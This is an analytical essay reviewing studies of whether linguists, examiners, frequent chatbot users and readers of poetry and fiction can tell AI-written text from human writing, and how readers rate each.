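Knowledge of language was not enough for linguists to reliably tell AI writing from human writing. Casal and Kessler (2023), in *Can linguists distinguish between ChatGPT/AI and human writing?*, asked experts in linguistics to judge whether people or AI had written research abstracts. The experts gave many reasons for their decisions but identified only 38.9% of the abstracts correctly. According to Neuroscience News' *AI vs. Human Writing*, 72 experts judged four abstracts each. None got all four right, and 13% got all four wrong.

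That is worse than guessing. If 72 people guessed, we would expect four or five perfect scores, and they would very rarely average as little as 39% over 288 judgements. The linguists seem to have noticed differences and interpreted them backwards. But if many of them read the same few abstracts, one or two misleading texts could have lowered the whole score, and we could conclude less about linguists in general. Research abstracts are also short and formulaic, so they leave little room for the habits of a human or AI writer to show.

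Kessler's conclusion that professors would be unable to distinguish a student's writing from AI text goes too far, because the linguists judged the texts within months of ChatGPT's release, when few of them can have read much of its output. Still, other specialists have had similar trouble. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a study by Hadan and colleagues in which peer reviewers in human-computer interaction did not do significantly better than chance when judging abstracts. It also cites Fiedler and Döpke, who found that experts did only slightly better than chance and had particular difficulty with professional-level AI text.

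University examiners know both their subject and how students usually write about it. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) submitted work written entirely by AI in five modules of a psychology degree at a British university. The markers, who did not know about the experiment, failed to detect 94% of the AI submissions and graded them on average half a grade boundary higher than the work of real students.

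This 94% is not comparable with the error rates of people who have to choose between "human" and "AI". The examiners' job was to mark the work, and they counted as detecting AI only if they became suspicious and said so. An examiner who expects nearly every script to be honest needs strong evidence before accusing someone. The same examiners might have picked out many more AI scripts if they had known that half the scripts were by AI. But the experiment is closer to what happens in a real university, and it shows that subject knowledge gave little protection when nobody prompted the markers to look for AI. The high grades may even have helped the AI scripts go undetected, since a busy examiner has less reason to question a good script.

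### Why using a model teaches more than reading its text

People do not seem to get much better at recognising AI text just by reading it. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, collected 9,164 judgements from 214 people on texts in ten genres. The participants were right about 59% of the time, and the researchers called their improvement during the study practically negligible. Rathi and colleagues' student readers did not improve with practice either.

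*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) reports an experiment in which 254 Czech speakers saw pairs of texts and had to say which one GPT-4o had written. Those who were told the right answer after each pair became more accurate, and their confidence came to match their accuracy better. Those who got no feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most certain. Many participants began with false beliefs about AI text, for example that it would be stylistically rigid.

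Using a model for writing may be such good training for recognising AI text because people who ask a chatbot for an article know who wrote it, so they get a correctly labelled example every time. Those who edit the article also have to read it closely, and they see the same phrases and sentence patterns return in the next draft. People who come across AI text online usually never find out that a model wrote it. The judge in finance also knew when a chatbot was answering, but had less reason to study the prose.

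Russell and colleagues did not test this explanation. They gave no training and compared people who already differed in many ways. People who are good at noticing style may be more likely to become editors, and editors who dislike AI prose may pay it more attention. The Czech experiment is better evidence that exposure itself causes improvement, because it compared people with and without feedback on the same task. However, it covered only one model and a short period.

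### Newer models

The frequent users judged text from models that are now about two years old. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026) extends the result to more kinds of text, but not to current models, because it first appeared in February 2025. Its 19 annotators averaged 87.6% accuracy across nine languages and nine domains. Like Russell and colleagues, the researchers sought the upper limit of human accuracy. Describing the differences between human and AI text in the prompt partly closed the gap in over half of cases, so a careful user could already make the judges' task harder.

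Tests on the general public do not settle whether frequent users have kept their advantage. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people could not reliably tell news written by six language models from news written by humans. People who reported more "domain expertise" were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.35, but the term meant familiarity with fake news, not knowledge of the articles' subjects or experience of writing with AI. Jones and Bergen found no consistent benefit from chatbot use, but they did not ask whether people edited AI text for a living, and short chat messages contain fewer clues than a 700-word article.

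Machine judges provide better evidence that current AI prose is still recognisable. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, including Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, gave language models a single document and a simple prompt, without a guidebook. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts, as many as the latest version of Pangram, and flagged only one of 9,687 human texts. GPT-4o's low scores with the guidebook were therefore probably due more to the model than to gaps in the written clues.

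Machine judges are also far cheaper. Russell and colleagues paid each judge $865 for 300 articles, so a five-judge vote cost about $14 an article. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs less than three cents a document. There is now little reason to hire frequent users to sort large numbers of texts, even if they are as good as ever.

The success of these models shows that the text contains enough information to identify its author, but people may not be able to use all of it. Some of these clues would be easy for a person to learn. According to the explanations that Desai and colleagues collected, Gemini's news articles still gave invented people common default names, much like the Emilys and Sarahs of 2024. Other clues have changed. The frequent users of 2025 associated dashes with human authors, whereas the 2026 models recognise Claude partly by the spaces it puts around its dashes. A judge who still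 used the old rule about dashes would mistake some of Claude's articles for human ones, much as Collins's outdated physics misled him.

Detection is much less reliable when a model copies a particular author. According to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*, the research group Epoch AI tested Pangram, GPTZero and a third program in 2026. The programs caught plain AI text almost perfectly but missed up to one in five texts that imitated a specific writer, and between 24% and 29% in scientific writing. The Dennett model was an early imitation of this kind. Because GPT-3 predated ChatGPT and had been trained on Dennett's books, its answers probably contained few of the stock phrases that frequent ChatGPT users rely on. In such cases, someone who knows the author's work may have more clues than someone who knows AI.

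Mathematical writing is harder still for Pangram. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged at most a quarter of the passages that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote for mathematical papers. The documents in Desai and colleagues' tests averaged about 750 words and were mostly ordinary prose, while a proof leaves much less room for personal style. *SnapJudge* then added 269 passages by GPT-6 Astra and 881 by Claude Opus 5.5 to the training data of its own detectors. One detector caught 27% of GPT-6 Astra's proofs before this change and 65% after it, without flagging any human passages in the test.

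Frequent users probably still have an advantage with ordinary articles, if they use current models and nobody has carefully instructed the model to write differently. User 3's performance collapsed when o1-pro appeared, which is a reason to doubt that any one user would keep this advantage for long without feedback. Testing this would require repeating the experiment with 2026 models and including recruits who fail the screening, so that the result applies to frequent users in general.

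## Poems in the style of famous poets

The best-known experiment on AI poetry took its judges from the general public, and most of them seldom read poems. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, asked 1,634 Americans to distinguish poems by famous poets from imitations by ChatGPT-3.5. The readers were right 46.6% of the time. Other readers, who rated poems without knowing who had written them, preferred the imitations. ChatGPT-3.5 dates from 2022, so the results are out of date as a measure of what machines can write, but they are still useful for understanding how people who know little about poetry judge poems.

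### Ten poets and fifty imitations

Porter and Machery took five poems by each of ten poets. The earliest were Geoffrey Chaucer, William Shakespeare and the seventeenth-century satirist Samuel Butler. Emily Dickinson, Walt Whitman and Lord Byron came from the nineteenth century, and Sylvia Plath, Allen Ginsberg and T. S. Eliot from the twentieth. Dorothea Lasky was the only one still living. *People cannot tell AI-generated from human-written poetry* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that Porter and Machery avoided each poet's most popular work. They then told ChatGPT to write a short poem in the style of each poet and kept the first five results, regardless of quality. Each reader was assigned one poet, whose name they knew, and saw that poet's five poems and the five imitations in random order, labelling each as written by a human or by AI.

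The readers made 16,340 judgements, half of them on genuine poems, and scored far enough below chance to suggest that they were slightly misreading a real difference between the poems and the imitations. They called the imitations human more often than they did the genuine poems. The five poems they were least likely to call human were all by real poets.

A few of the imitations copied lines from the poets themselves. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, examined all fifty in *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024). One of the Chaucer poems is the opening of the *Canterbury Tales* with some lines missing, and one of the Dickinson poems begins with a whole stanza of hers. A reader who recognised Chaucer's words and answered "human" therefore got it wrong. Knowing the poet was a disadvantage in such cases, but there were too few of them to change the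 average much.

### How much readers liked the imitations

In the second experiment, a different group of 696 people read ten poems from the same collection. Five were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Lasky, and the other five were imitations of the remaining poets. The readers rated each poem from 1 to 7 on fourteen scales: overall quality, beauty, imagery, rhythm, sound, lyricism, wit, originality, profundity, meaning, how moving and how inspiring it was, and how well it conveyed a mood and a theme.

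Porter and Machery divided these readers at random into three groups. They told one group that each poem was by a named poet and another that each was by an AI program, regardless of who had actually written it. They told the third group nothing, and these readers rated each poem and then guessed who had written it. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed the ratings of overall quality.

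| Comparison | Difference in rating |
|---|---|
| Imitations over genuine poems, among readers told nothing | 1.12 |
| "By a named poet" over "by an AI program" | 0.81 |
| Poems the reader believed human over poems the reader believed AI, among readers told nothing | 0.89 |

Readers preferred the imitations by a wide margin, rating them 5.30 on average against 4.18 for the genuine poems. This difference was larger than the effect of telling people who the author was. Part of the effect of naming the author may be due to fame, because a label with Shakespeare's name identifies a famous poet, not just a human one.

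The first figure depends on which five genuine poems the readers saw. Four of the five Chaucer poems in the collection are in Middle English, which most Americans find hard to read, and there is a good chance that the readers rated one of these. That would lower the average rating for human poets without showing much about the readers' taste.

### From easy to human

Porter and Machery explain both results the same way. Readers expect to like human poems more than machine poems. An imitation usually expresses one obvious mood or theme, so readers find it easier to understand, like it more, and take that as a sign that a human wrote it. They may struggle to find any meaning in a genuine poem and conclude that a machine produced something incoherent.

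The imitation of Plath, which Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?* prints in full, is an example of a poem that is easy to understand. Its speaker is "alone and lost" in a world of "pain and sorrow", and it is plainly about unhappiness. The poem that readers most often took for AI was Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript", a satire on the readers of a newspaper. One participant complained that it made no sense and did not "COME FROM SOMEONE THAT HAS FEELINGS".

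Some of these steps have better evidence than others. The effect of the labels supports the first, since people rated poems higher when they thought a poet had written them. People were also more likely to guess that a poem was human-written if they liked it. Chen and colleagues found that the probability of a "human" answer rose by 11.5 percentage points with each extra point of rated quality, and that the increase was almost the same for imitations and genuine poems.

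The data do not show that liking a poem caused readers' guesses about its author. Readers rated the poems first, but someone who suspected a machine by the second line could have marked the poem down for that reason. Telling people the author changed their ratings by 0.81 points, so a private suspicion might change them too. Chen and colleagues leave the direction of causation open, and both processes could operate at once.

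The weakest step in Porter and Machery's explanation is the claim that readers like poems more when they are easier to understand. None of the fourteen scales measured how easy a poem was to understand. The evidence comes mainly from the first experiment, in which readers wrote variations of "doesn't make sense" more often about the genuine poems, but those readers did not say how much they liked the poems. This step could be tested by giving half the readers a short prose summary of each genuine poem. If Porter and Machery are right, those readers should like the poems more and call them human more often.

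Liking may not have been the only influence. Readers rated the imitations 1.12 points higher than the genuine poems, and each point of liking went with 11.5 percentage points more "human" answers, so the imitations should have received about 13 percentage points more. The actual gap was 6 points, with 61% of the imitations and 55% of the genuine poems called human. This suggests that readers also noticed something that pointed them toward the right answer, but that their liking outweighed it. The estimate is rough because it comes from ten poems and assumes that the link between liking and guessing is the same across poems as within a single poem.

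### A rule about stanzas and rhyme

Davis largely accepts the explanation of why readers preferred the imitations. He thinks it may be perfectly reasonable to prefer a cheerful, shallow poem to a difficult one. He objects to the word "indistinguishable" in the title of Porter and Machery's paper, because the two sets of poems look very different to anyone who pays attention to their form.

Davis set aside the Chaucer quotation and looked at the other 49 imitations. Two were single couplets, five were Shakespearean sonnets (fourteen lines ending in a couplet), and the remaining 42 consisted of four-line stanzas. Most of these stanzas rhymed AABB or ABAB. Almost every poem alternated stressed and unstressed syllables. Even the imitations of Whitman, who is famous for free verse, used rhyming four-line stanzas.

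His rule labels a poem as ChatGPT's if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas that rhyme AABB or ABAB. This correctly labels 87.8% of the imitations and 88% of the genuine poems. Five of its six mistakes on genuine poems are Shakespeare's sonnets. The rule is useless for Shakespeare, since it labels all ten poems under Shakespeare's name as ChatGPT's, but for the other nine poets it labels about 92% of the poems correctly.

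Davis devised the rule after seeing the poems, so it looks better than it would on new ones. He checked it against an anthology of 702 human poems, and it classified 85% of them correctly. That check did not test the rule on new machine poems, and ChatGPT might have written differently with a more detailed instruction. Davis also suggests that readers would have liked the human poems better if the experiment had used Longfellow, Housman or Kipling. But these poets often wrote regular rhyming stanzas, so the rule would presumably have made more mistakes with them.

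Still, the rule shows that the texts could be told apart, even though the readers did not do so. A reader can apply it by counting lines and checking rhymes, without any taste in poetry. The readers seem to have lacked familiarity with AI. Someone who had asked ChatGPT for half a dozen poems in 2023 would probably have noticed how similar they were. Davis expects that readers would have scored very high if they had first seen five labelled examples of each kind. Porter and Machery did not test this, but the Czech experiment in which feedback improved people's accuracy makes Davis's prediction plausible.

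### Two poems about a bird

One of the Dickinson imitations opens with "A bird came down the walk", a line Dickinson wrote herself. Participants may not have seen her poem in the study, since Porter and Machery avoided the most popular ones, but a trained reader can notice that the line is hers.

In Dickinson's first stanza the bird, unaware that anyone is watching, bites a worm in half and eats it raw. In the imitation, the bird hops along the grass while the speaker watches "with a gentle talk" and feels "the world amass". The first phrase doesn't make sense, and it is hard to tell what the second means. Davis points out that Dante Gabriel Rossetti used "amass" to describe clouded skies, where the meaning is clear. Both odd phrases end a line, where "talk" has to rhyme with "walk" and "amass" with "grass", so a trained reader will suspect that the words were chosen only for the rhyme.

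The rhymes also differ. The imitation rhymes all four lines of its stanza, while Dickinson rhymes only the second and fourth. Later in her poem, even these rhymes become approximate, as when she rhymes "Crumb" with "Home". According to Smithsonian magazine, Porter has remarked that Dickinson sometimes breaks the expected rhyme on purpose and that the imitations never did. This weakness persisted after ChatGPT-3.5. *Will AI have a taste all of its own?*, in The Common Reader, reports that GPT-4.5 could not produce approximate rhymes, even when asked to define them first.

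However, readers can't tell who wrote a line just by noticing that it is weak, because many human poets have padded lines to reach a rhyme. To conclude that a machine wrote it, they also have to know that Dickinson was unlikely to write so badly and that ChatGPT often did.

### Why experience of poetry did not help

Porter and Machery found no measurable advantage for participants who reported more experience with poetry, though these readers should have done better if trained readers can see all this. The result counts against the view that participants made mistakes because they knew little about poetry.

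One possible reason is that the sample contained very few experienced poetry readers. Davis notes that 90.4% of the participants read poetry a few times a year or less, 55.8% called themselves "not very familiar" with it, and 66.8% were not at all familiar with their assigned poet. That leaves about 157 people who read poetry more often. Suppose that five of them were specialists who were right 90% of the time, while the other 152 did no better than the less frequent readers. The group's average would rise by only about 1.4 percentage points, which is too little to detect reliably.

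The result suggests that ordinary reading doesn't help much. The 157 people made about 1,570 judgements, enough to clearly distinguish even 55% accuracy from chance. Memory can't have helped them much either, since Davis recognised only two of the fifty genuine poems.

Experience with poetry may even have misled readers. People who know some older poetry associate regular metre and rhyme with human poets, because most poets in English wrote that way for centuries. They could reasonably take neat rhymes in a poem "by Byron" as a sign that Byron wrote it. Finnish judges made a similar mistake when they took natural colloquial Finnish as a sign that the writer was a person.

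People who write poetry also seem to use how much they like a poem as a clue to whether a human wrote it, which misleads only those who prefer the imitations. In Chen and colleagues' reanalysis, each extra point of rated quality made poetry writers 13.2 percentage points more likely to answer "human", a slightly larger effect than for readers as a whole.

### Unsigned poems in 1929

Readers rejected difficult poems long before they could suspect that AI had written them. The critic I. A. Richards gave his students thirteen poems without the poets' names and asked them to write criticisms, which he analysed in *Practical Criticism* (1929). Davis quotes George Orwell's 1944 account of the results. The students gave a good deal of praise to a piece by Alfred Noyes that Orwell considered "completely spurious bombast", and one compared it to Keats. They responded coldly to a sonnet by John Donne,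 although Donne was then at the height of his reputation. One student called a poem by Gerard Manley Hopkins the worst they had ever read, and another wrote only "Pish-posh!"

Richards was a literary critic, so his students were probably more interested in poetry than Porter and Machery's participants. They knew that a person had written every poem but still disliked several of the difficult ones. In his list of the difficulties that readers face, Richards put failure to understand a poem's plain sense first. His experiment supports the part of Porter and Machery's explanation that connects difficulty with dislike, but it cannot support the part about authorship, because he did not ask the students to identify the author.

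The experiment shows that the students disagreed with established critics once the famous names were removed. Orwell concluded that many self-described lovers of poetry could no more tell a good poem from a bad one than a dog could do arithmetic, but this treats a preference judgement as if it had a correct answer.

The same disagreement appears in more recent work. *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (Sawicki, Grzes and colleagues, 2025) used where each of 90 poems was published as a measure of its quality. The best set of non-expert rankings had a correlation of 0.38 with this measure, where 1 would be perfect agreement, while the language model Claude 3 Opus reached 0.87. The model evidently predicted editors' choices well, but this doesn't prove that the editors were right.

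### Newer models and better-read judges

Non-experts have not done better with a newer model. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), Marklová, Vinš and colleagues gave GPT-4.5 the first part of Czech poems and asked it to add a stanza to each. They then showed 126 Czech speakers either the model's stanza or the poet's own continuation. The readers correctly identified a stanza as human or AI 45.8% of the time overall, and only 40.2% of the time for contemporary poems. They rated the AI stanzas higher than the poets', and the more they liked a stanza, the less likely they were to identify its author correctly.

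Readers could again have used form as a clue. The contemporary Czech poets mostly did not rhyme, but GPT-4.5 often added rhymes when it continued their work. Experience with poetry made no difference here either, although only nine participants had an advanced or professional background. In a pilot study, many literature students had also failed to tell human and AI poetry apart.

Hebrew poems gave a similar result with somewhat better-trained judges. In *Creating a digital poet*, Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026) coached GPT-4 for seven months through poetry-workshop sessions of criticism and revision. Fifty humanities students and graduates then each read three of its poems and three by established poets. They judged 52% of GPT-4's poems and 54% of the poets' poems to be human. Average accuracy was 51%, with a 95% interval of roughly 45% to 57%, so any skill at telling the poems apart was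 probably small.

This was a harder test than Porter and Machery's. Tohar and colleagues chose the machine's poems from a larger batch, partly to avoid near-duplicates, whereas Porter and Machery took the first ones generated. GPT-4 had also failed to learn strict metre and rhyme in Hebrew, so it wrote free verse, and judges could not have relied on a rule like Davis's. However, a humanities degree does not necessarily include training in poetry, and the judges may have included historians who had not read poems in years.

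Korean literature students did better at telling human poems from those a model wrote with ordinary instructions. In *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026), five students ranked sets of three poems by how naturally each read as a human's. Each set had one poem by a person, one by GPT-5.2, and one by GPT-5.2 with extra guidance about form. First place earned two points and second place one. Over 40 sets, the human poems averaged 48.8 points per judge, the guided poems 45.0, and the unguided poems 26.2.

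The students could therefore tell that something was wrong with the plain GPT-5.2 poems, although nobody has shown that untrained readers could not do the same. Seeing the poems side by side probably helped them. Their advantage almost disappeared when the machine's poems had a more natural form, so they may have relied mainly on form. Five judges are too few to show that the guided poems were as convincing as the human ones.

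When a kind of poetry has strict rules, experts can also judge whether a poem follows them. Two scholars of classical Chinese poetry marked 150 machine-written poems for *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (2025). They gave Google's Gemma an average of 4.56 for keeping to its theme but 1.72 for following the rules of metre. Some of its lines contained English words. Language models that marked the same poems missed the metrical faults, so they would have been poor substitutes for the scholars.

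Poets have rarely been the judges. *Human versus artificial creativity* (Holyoak, 2026) describes a comparison of just two poems. Keith Holyoak, a psychologist and poet, spent three and a half months on a poem inspired by a dying prince's words in a television series, and GPT-5 wrote one from the same words in a few seconds. Two other poets, who did not know which was which, found that the human poem used a complex form to express a nuanced view, while GPT-5's had a simple, conventional structure and offered "bland platitudes".

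A single pair of poems is weak evidence of how often poets would prefer a human's work, and GPT-5 had no chance to revise its attempt as Holyoak did. But the two poets' complaints are much like Davis's complaints about ChatGPT-3.5. Their preference was the opposite of that of Porter and Machery's readers, so if they had assumed that the better poem was human, they would have been right.

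## Short fiction judged by trained writers and ordinary readers

Experiments on AI poetry have seldom asked poets and the public to judge the same poems, so differences between their verdicts could be due to the poems rather than the readers. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) avoided this problem in an experiment on prose, reported in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, by showing trained writers and ordinary readers the same pairs of passages. A person wrote one passage in each pair and a language model wrote the other, both in the style of the same well-known author.

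### The writers and the readers

The 28 human writers came from leading American programmes for the Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the country's highest degree in creative writing. Several have since won fellowships or signed contracts with major publishers. The writers earned $75 per passage and had no time limit.

The 28 writers imitated 50 authors, including Margaret Atwood, Salman Rushdie and Han Kang. They are the "expert human writers" in the paper's title. For each author, they received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of a real passage by that author. They then wrote up to 450 words with the same content as the passage. This tested their prose more than their storytelling, because nobody had to invent a plot. Judges never compared the models' writing with the famous authors' own passages, so the experiment can't show that anyone prefers a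 model's writing to Atwood's.

The same 28 writers then acted as the expert judges, though none judged their own work. The lay readers were 516 people with college degrees, recruited through Prolific in the United States and Britain. The judges saw the passages in random order, without being told which one was the machine's.

Three trained writers and about twenty lay readers judged each pair of passages. For quality, they chose the better written passage. For style, they also saw the original author's passage and chose the imitation that better captured the author's style. They explained each choice in two or three sentences. All the judgements were preferences, and Chakrabarty and colleagues did not ask anyone to say who had written a passage.

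### Prompting and fine-tuning

In the prompting condition, three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions as the human writers, including the 20 excerpts. The models had no further training on the author. The condition produced 150 pairs, with three human passages for each of the 50 authors.

For the fine-tuning condition, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors and cut them into pieces of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o wrote a plain description of what happened in each piece. The researchers then trained a separate version of GPT-4o for each author to turn these descriptions back into the author's words. They left the passages that the human writers had worked from out of the training data, and checked that the models did not copy sentences from the books. Each fine-tuned model wrote one passage, which was paired with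 each of the three human passages for that author, making 90 pairs.

The fine-tuned models were trained on everything an author had published, while the human writers received 20 excerpts, so the contest between them was rather unequal. This matters less for comparing the two groups of judges, because they read the same passages.

### How the verdicts changed

In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that the judges favoured the machine's passage, and a ratio below 1 means that they favoured the human passage. The percentages show how often they chose the machine's passage. Chakrabarty and colleagues report these percentages for the fine-tuned models, and the others are approximations calculated from the odds ratios.

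| Judges and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| Lay readers, style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| Lay readers, quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The odds ratios make the preferences look larger than they were. If readers choose the machine's passage 74% of the time, its odds are 74 to 26, or about 2.8. The odds for the human passage are 26 to 74, or about 0.35, and dividing the first figure by the second gives roughly 8. Every choice for one passage is also a choice against the other, so the ratio counts the preference twice. The trained writers chose the human passage between two and a half and three times as often as the prompted one, which Chakrabarty and colleagues describe as a six- to eight-fold preference.

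The trained writers rejected the prompted models' prose on quality, while the lay readers mildly preferred it. Both groups favoured the fine-tuned models' prose on both questions, the lay readers more strongly.

The trained writers' 58% for quality is the least secure of these results. It comes from 270 judgements, three for each pair, and the three writers who judged a pair usually agreed, so their answers are not independent. The main analysis allows for one reader judging many pairs, but not for several readers judging the same pair. When both are taken into account, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, so the range just includes 50%. The evidence that the trained writers stopped preferring the human passages is therefore stronger than the evidence that they came to prefer the machine's. Their preference for the machine's style is much clearer.

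### How far the judges agreed with one another

Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement within each group using kappa, which is 0 if judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree.

| Judges and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, style | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Trained writers, quality | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Lay readers, style | 0.10 | 0.26 |
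| Lay readers, quality | 0.08 | 0.12 |

A kappa of 0.41 means that two trained writers chose the same passage about three times out of four. Two lay readers, with a kappa of 0.08, did so only a little more than half the time.

Chakrabarty and colleagues expected lay readers to agree less because their tastes vary. Some may also have been careless, although the researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write their explanations. But carelessness would pull the group's choices towards 50%, so it can't explain why lay readers favoured the machine more than the trained writers did.

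The trained writers agreed most about quality when one of the passages came from a fine-tuned model. In most of these pairs, they agreed on which passage was better, but they chose the model's only 58% of the time. Their shared standard of good prose had therefore almost stopped distinguishing the model's writing from a person's.

### What fine-tuning removed

Chakrabarty and colleagues think that fine-tuning reversed the trained writers' verdict by removing the quirks of AI prose, especially clichés. The AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between a prompted passage's detector score and the trained writers' choices. Cliché density and two other features of style together accounted for about a quarter. After fine-tuning, these features no longer explained anything measurable.

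That leaves about three quarters of the link unexplained, so clichés may be only a small part of what the writers disliked. They could also have objected to unnecessary exposition or to something about the rhythm that nobody measured.

The detector scores add little information beyond authorship, because the detector gave high scores to nearly all the prompted passages and to none of the human ones. Among the trained writers, the odds of choosing a passage for its style fell by a factor of 6.3 as its score rose from 0 to 1. That factor is close to the reciprocal of the odds ratio of 0.16.

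The experiment itself is better evidence. For each of the 30 authors, the same three human passages were compared first with text from prompted models and then with text from a fine-tuned one. The trained writers' verdict changed, so they must have been objecting to something in the prompted text that fine-tuning could remove. The comparison isn't perfect, because the prompted passages came from three models and the fine-tuned ones only from GPT-4o, but the difference in models alone seems unlikely to have caused such a large change.

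After fine-tuning, judges chose the machine's text more often for 29 of the 30 authors on style and for 24 on quality. These counts combine both groups of judges, and lay readers made about seven in eight of the judgements, so the counts are weak evidence of what the trained writers preferred. Removing the quirks was also cheap. Training a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276, before any editing.

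### Whether trained writers would recognise the machine

The trained writers' dislike of the prompted passages suggests that they could often have identified the artificial text by assuming that the worse passage was the machine's. This rule would have failed with the fine-tuned models, and on style it would have misled them about three times out of four.

Nobody asked them who wrote the passages, though, and a writer can admire a passage while suspecting a machine wrote it. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New Yorker essay by the novelist Vauhini Vara, in which accomplished novelists struggled to tell fine-tuned imitations from human writing. That comes closer to testing recognition, but a magazine essay is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

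The writers were also trained in prose in general, not in any one author. A scholar who has spent years on Atwood might notice that an imitation gets her sense of humour wrong, much as the Dennett specialists could draw on their knowledge of his work. Longer texts would give such a reader more evidence. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that the models they tested could not sustain plot and theme over thousands of words without human help, and this weakness does not show in a 450-word passage.

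The signs that prose is AI-written can therefore be side effects of how companies train general-purpose chatbots, and may change as that training changes. The models tested here date from 2024, so trained writers might judge prompted passages from newer models differently.

### The Villanova stories

A Villanova University study used complete short stories and more readers, but no trained judges. In *Bot or not* (Sears and Weisberg, *Judgment and Decision Making*, August 2026), 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, three written by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. Sydney Sears and the psychologist Deena Skolnick Weisberg told half the readers that a person had written their story and the other half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who wrote it.

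Readers rated ChatGPT's stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for how engaging they were, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). Ratings rose about 3% when readers believed that a person had written the story. ChatGPT's stories labeled as human-written got the highest ratings, according to the publisher's statement in The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

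The large number of readers makes the averages for these six stories fairly precise, but it does not make up for having so few stories. Three other human stories might have beaten ChatGPT's, and adding another thousand readers for the original six would not have shown this.

About 900 other people then read one story of each kind and guessed where each came from. They were right 39% of the time in one test and 52% in the other. Sears and Weisberg correctly conclude that readers did no better than chance. But if guessing would give 50%, the readers who scored 39% were probably misreading a real difference, as Porter and Machery's poetry readers seem to have done. With only two stories per reader, one odd human story might be enough to cause the low score.

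Readers who rated themselves as more expert in AI guessed more accurately, but those who claimed expertise in literature did not. In a comment quoted by Il Foglio, Weisberg went further and said that people with a literary background were less accurate. Frequent ChatGPT users were also better at judging articles, which fits the finding about AI expertise, though readers rated their own expertise in both fields.

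Holloway, in *News Summary*, a report for independent authors, concludes that people immersed in the world of creativity generally can't find differences between human and AI stories. The Villanova readers are poor evidence for this, because someone on a survey website who claims to know a lot about novels may never have written one. The MFA writers, who do write fiction, certainly noticed something in the prompted passages. Much of the coverage has focused on the public. Weisberg's research suggests that people "might be pretty happy with bot-generated prose", as Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) put it in December.

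Readers with more practice have also preferred AI stories to some human ones. In August 2025, the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran a public blind test that compared AI with four fantasy authors, including Robin Hobb and Janny Wurts, using eight very short stories. About 3,000 people voted on whether the first story was by a human or AI (Lawrence, 2025). Readers preferred AI stories to one by a well-known author, which dismayed the fan who wrote PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*.

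The voters were mostly keen readers of novels, so inexperience with fiction is not a good explanation. But Lawrence thinks such readers generally rate short stories lower than books, and that shorter stories are harder to tell well. The format may have suited the machine better than the novelists.

### What an author's name does to a story

Other experiments have found that people rate fiction lower when they think AI wrote it. In the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024), readers rated stories lower when they were labeled as AI-written, even if a person had written them. The University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026) reports the same kind of penalty when AI had only assisted the writer, with people judging identical writing as less authentic and less enjoyable.

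The penalty for AI authorship may not affect what readers do. *Preferences for Human vs. AI-Generated Stories* describes an experiment in which one group knew a story was by AI and another wrongly believed a person had written it. The first group rated the story lower, but both groups spent about the same amount of time and money on it. Perhaps the label changed what people thought they should say more than how much they wanted to keep reading.

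Bias against AI may also have affected the MFA writers' verdict. Nobody told them which passages were AI-generated, but they may have guessed from the clichés. A bias as small as the one at Villanova could not have raised their preference for the human passages from 50% to 73%, but professional writers have more reason than most people to resent AI, so their bias might be larger. Chakrabarty and colleagues could have checked whether the writers had guessed by asking them, after each choice, which passage they thought was AI-generated.

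Il Foglio concludes too quickly from the Villanova results that the value people attach to a human author is an "aesthetic prejudice", because an overall rating can't show whether readers misjudged the prose or lost interest for another reason. Someone who reads Annie Ernaux partly because she writes about her own life could lose interest on learning that a machine invented the text, without misjudging the prose. But a reader who calls a story's sentences clumsy only because the label mentions ChatGPT is making a mistake, since the sentences are the same under either label.

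### Is the lay preference a mistake?

The lay readers' mild preference for the prompted passages could be an error that training in writing corrects, or a difference in what people want from fiction. Calling it an error requires saying what the readers got wrong. A reasonable test is whether they would give up the preference after noticing something they had missed in the text. Someone who admires a phrase as fresh may change their mind on learning that it is a stock phrase, but someone who likes a story because it is easy to follow on the train probably won't.

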